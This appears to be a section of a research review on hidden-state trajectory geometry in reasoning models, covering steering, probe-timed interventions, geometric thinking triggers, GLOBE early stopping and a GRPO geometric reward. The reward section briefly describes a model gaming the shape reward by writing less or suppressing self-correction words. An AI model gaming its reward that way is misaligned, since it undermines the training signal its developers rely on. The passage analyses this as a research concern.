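Gjølbye and colleagues found that trajectory geometry varies with a problem's difficulty even after a correction for length. To test whether the model's representation of difficulty produces this link, they used linear probes to find a direction in the hidden states that predicts difficulty, and moved the states along it. If this direction controlled the trajectory's shape, moving the states further should change the shape more, but they found no such effect.

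This counts against one explanation of what shapes the trajectory, but it doesn't test whether the shape affects the answer. It also doesn't rule out a role for difficulty, because a probe can detect difficulty along a direction the model doesn't use, or the model may represent difficulty in a form a linear probe can't capture.

There is also a simple geometric reason why a push might do little. If researchers add the same vector $c$ to the state at every token, it cancels out of the updates:

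$$(h_t + c) - (h_{t-1} + c) = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

Such a push could change the geometry only indirectly, through later layers or the words the model goes on to write. Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that the cause of the link between difficulty and geometry is still unknown.

### Thinking longer at selected moments

Sun and colleagues also used their correctness probe to decide when to intervene. When the model was about to give its answer, they inserted a phrase that started another step or called for checking, or they pushed the hidden state away from the end-of-reasoning region. They tried this on every question, and then only on the 12.3% of questions where the probe predicted a wrong answer.

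The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The middle column is calculated from the effect of acting on all questions, since acting on a random 12.3% of them should have 12.3% of that effect on average.

| Intervention | Every question | Random 12.3% (calculated) | Questions flagged by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start another step | −1.59 | −0.20 | +0.91 |
| "Let me double-check" | −11.70 | −1.44 | +0.23 |
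| "Wait" | −30.50 | −3.75 | −0.68 |
| "Hmm" | −36.00 | −4.43 | −0.61 |
| Push away from the end, last layers | +0.45 | +0.06 | +0.76 |
| Push away from the end, middle layers | +0.38 | +0.05 | +0.76 |

The probe does better than random selection in every row, so it is useful for choosing when to intervene. The gains are small because most flagged errors are hard to fix. The probe flagged about 162 answers, and 90 of them were wrong. Starting another step corrected 26 of the wrong answers but made 14 of the roughly 72 correct ones wrong. Because the probe doesn't measure bending, its success isn't evidence about curvature.

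Liang and colleagues come closer to testing curvature, because one of their triggers is the update cosine itself. They used tau-Bench, the source of the Airline and Retail tasks, with two Qwen3 models that can respond directly or think first in a long chain of thought. The cosine rule turns thinking on for the first two turns, when the cosine is not yet defined, and afterward whenever the cosine falls below a threshold. Another rule uses the variance slope, and a trained classifier combines both measures with the agent's last three actions. They ran each task five times.

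These are the success rates in percent, with the average number of tokens per task in thousands:

| When the agent thinks | Retail, 14B | Airline, 14B | Retail, 32B | Airline, 32B | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.6 | 19.6 | 34.7 | 13.6 | 24.1 | 104.8 |
| First two turns only | 36.1 | 34.8 | 40.5 | 28.0 | 34.9 | 99.5 |
| Always | 30.7 | 35.6 | 38.4 | 36.4 | 35.3 | 104.1 |
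| High variance slope | 39.3 | 39.2 | 41.2 | 32.8 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| Low update cosine | 39.7 | 38.4 | 44.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 91.9 |
| Trained classifier | 39.8 | 42.0 | 40.5 | 36.4 | 39.7 | 96.4 |

The headline result is that geometric triggers raise success from 24.1% to 39.6% while using 11.2% fewer tokens. An agent that never thinks scores 24.1%, and the 39.6% matches the average from choosing the better geometric trigger in each setting after seeing the results. Most of the gain comes from thinking at all, since thinking on just the first two turns brings success to 34.9%. The update cosine adds about 4.5 points to that.

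Those extra points are still worth having, particularly since the cosine trigger used 12% fewer tokens than always thinking. Part of the saving probably comes from fewer long episodes. On Retail with the 14B model, 34 episodes reached the 50-turn limit with the cosine trigger, compared with 100 when the agent always thought.

The cosine trigger's advantage over always thinking is much clearer in Retail than in Airline. It gained 9.0 and 5.8 points in Retail, but in Airline it gained 2.8 points with the smaller model and lost 1.2 with the larger one. The Airline scores are all multiples of 0.4%, as 50 tasks with five runs each would give, so the differences there amount to seven and three episodes out of 250. The weaker Airline result is surprising if the trigger works by detecting imminent failure, because the cosine separated successful from failed episodes better in Airline.

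The variance-slope trigger's 38.1% is even harder to explain, because the trigger turns thinking on when the slope is high, and failed episodes had lower slopes. Perhaps thinking on only some turns helps, regardless of which turns they are. Testing this would require a policy that turns thinking on at random turns as often as the cosine trigger does, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The closest thing to such a control is a set of triggers based on the agent's predicted next action. On Retail with the 14B model, thinking before reading a record gave 39.3%, almost the same as the cosine trigger, while thinking before responding to the customer gave 29.0%. On Airline, thinking before responding was the best of these rules, at 37.2%. So timing seems to matter, unless the rules differ mainly in how often they trigger thinking. But a rule that used no geometry did nearly as well as the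 cosine trigger, once the researchers knew which action to choose.

### Stopping when the text goes in circles

GLOBE, an early-stopping method by Peng and colleagues, acts directly on reversals in a path of text embeddings. It can therefore show whether reversals are a useful signal, but not what happens when hidden states bend.

Early in the reasoning, GLOBE has the model write a short trial answer whenever words like "Wait" appear or the model seems about to stop reasoning. If the model assigns high enough probabilities to the tokens of the trial answer, GLOBE ends the reasoning. After four reversals, GLOBE stops running these trials and instead ends the reasoning once there have been at least eight reversals and the directness of the path is at most 0.14.

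Across two models and five benchmarks, GLOBE cut output by 49.7%, and average accuracy was 80.58%, compared with 80.04% for full reasoning. But the trajectory rule may work largely as a length limit. If all segments of a text are equally similar to one another, every bend counts as a reversal, and the directness after $n$ segments is $1/(n-1)$. Eight reversals require ten segments, at which point the directness is 1/9, or 0.11, so the rule stops the text at ten segments, whatever the content. The same happens if neighboring segments have a similarity of 0.6 and all other pairs have 0.4.

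In one test, removing the directness condition lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 5.1 points in all six combinations of model and task, so the condition seems to prevent some harmful stops. Still, stopping every solution after a fixed number of segments would be a good comparison.

The largest reported benefit of the trajectory rule is probably exaggerated. Removing the rule lowered Gemma-4-12B's accuracy on GSM8K from 95.1% to 62.2%, because the model often kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. But the same model scored 94.3% with no early stopping at all, so something else in the modified method must have contributed to the drop.

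Early stopping can also correct errors. On GSM8K with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it corrected 29.8% of the answers that were wrong after full reasoning and made 0.94% of the right ones wrong. The model rarely failed, so these percentages correspond to only 14 answers corrected and 12 made wrong. It scored 96.3% on this benchmark even with thinking turned off, so cutting its reasoning short put little accuracy at risk.

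### Rewarding the shape during training

Jiang and colleagues used the two features from TRACED as part of a reward. Their starting point was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several solutions to each question, here eight, and training makes the better ones more likely. The ordinary reward depends on whether the answer is right and properly formatted. They added a geometric score:

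$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,\big(\text{Norm}(M) - \text{Norm}(K)\big)$$

Here $M$ is net displacement per token, $K$ is average extrinsic curvature, and Norm stands for a normalization of each feature. The accuracies in percent were as follows:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary reward | With geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 30.93 | 39.65 | 43.97 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | 24.60 | 28.33 | 30.65 |
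| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 62.25 | 67.83 | 71.22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 44.00 | 47.20 | 50.10 |

The geometric score improved results by 2.3 to 4.3 points in all four comparisons. Jiang and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and report one number for each setup. If each model was trained only once, a different random seed could change the gain, and we can't tell by how much.

The researchers suggest that the geometric score helps by breaking ties. When all eight solutions to a hard question are wrong, they all get the same ordinary reward, so the model learns nothing from the question unless the geometric score ranks them. This is plausible, but it also means that on the hardest questions, differences in reward depend only on the shape of the hidden-state trajectories.

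The weight of 0.1 may not limit this much, because the standard version of GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If four of the eight wrong solutions have a geometric score of 1 and the other four have −1, their rewards are 0.1 and −0.1. The standard deviation is 0.1, so dividing by it gives 1 and −1. Four right and four wrong solutions with ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 would also become 1 and −1, so the model would learn as strongly from shape as it normally does from correctness.

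A model could improve its geometric score without reasoning any better. The easiest way would be to write less, because $M$ penalizes long solutions. The model might also learn to avoid words like "wait", even when it has a mistake to correct. Shorter solutions could still raise accuracy, for example if small models otherwise ramble or reach the length limit before giving an answer.

Jiang and colleagues compare their reward only with the ordinary one. Comparing it with a reward for short solutions would show how much of the gain comes from brevity, and comparing it with a random score would show whether breaking ties is enough by itself. Separate training runs, one with displacement and one with curvature, would show whether curvature contributes anything. Measuring the trajectories after training would also help, because higher accuracy doesn't mean they became straighter.

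### Changing only the bend

Steering, triggers and early stopping all had some practical benefit when tested, and the geometric reward may have one too. None of these experiments shows that curvature causes errors, because none changes curvature while keeping position, length and the amount of thinking the same. King and colleagues came closest by shifting hidden states to change the turning angle, but they measured next-word entropy in texts the model had not written, not whether answers were right.

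Researchers could test this more directly by rotating an update in a middle layer while a model solves a problem. Suppose the latest update turns 90 degrees from the previous one. They could move the current state to reduce the turn to 60 degrees while keeping the update's length, which shifts the state by about half that length. As a control, they could rotate the update by 30 degrees within the directions perpendicular to the previous update. This shifts the state equally far and keeps the update's length, but the turn stays at 90 degrees. If straightening the turns corrected more wrong answers than the control did, and sharpening them made more right answers wrong, we would have good evidence that bending itself affects correctness.
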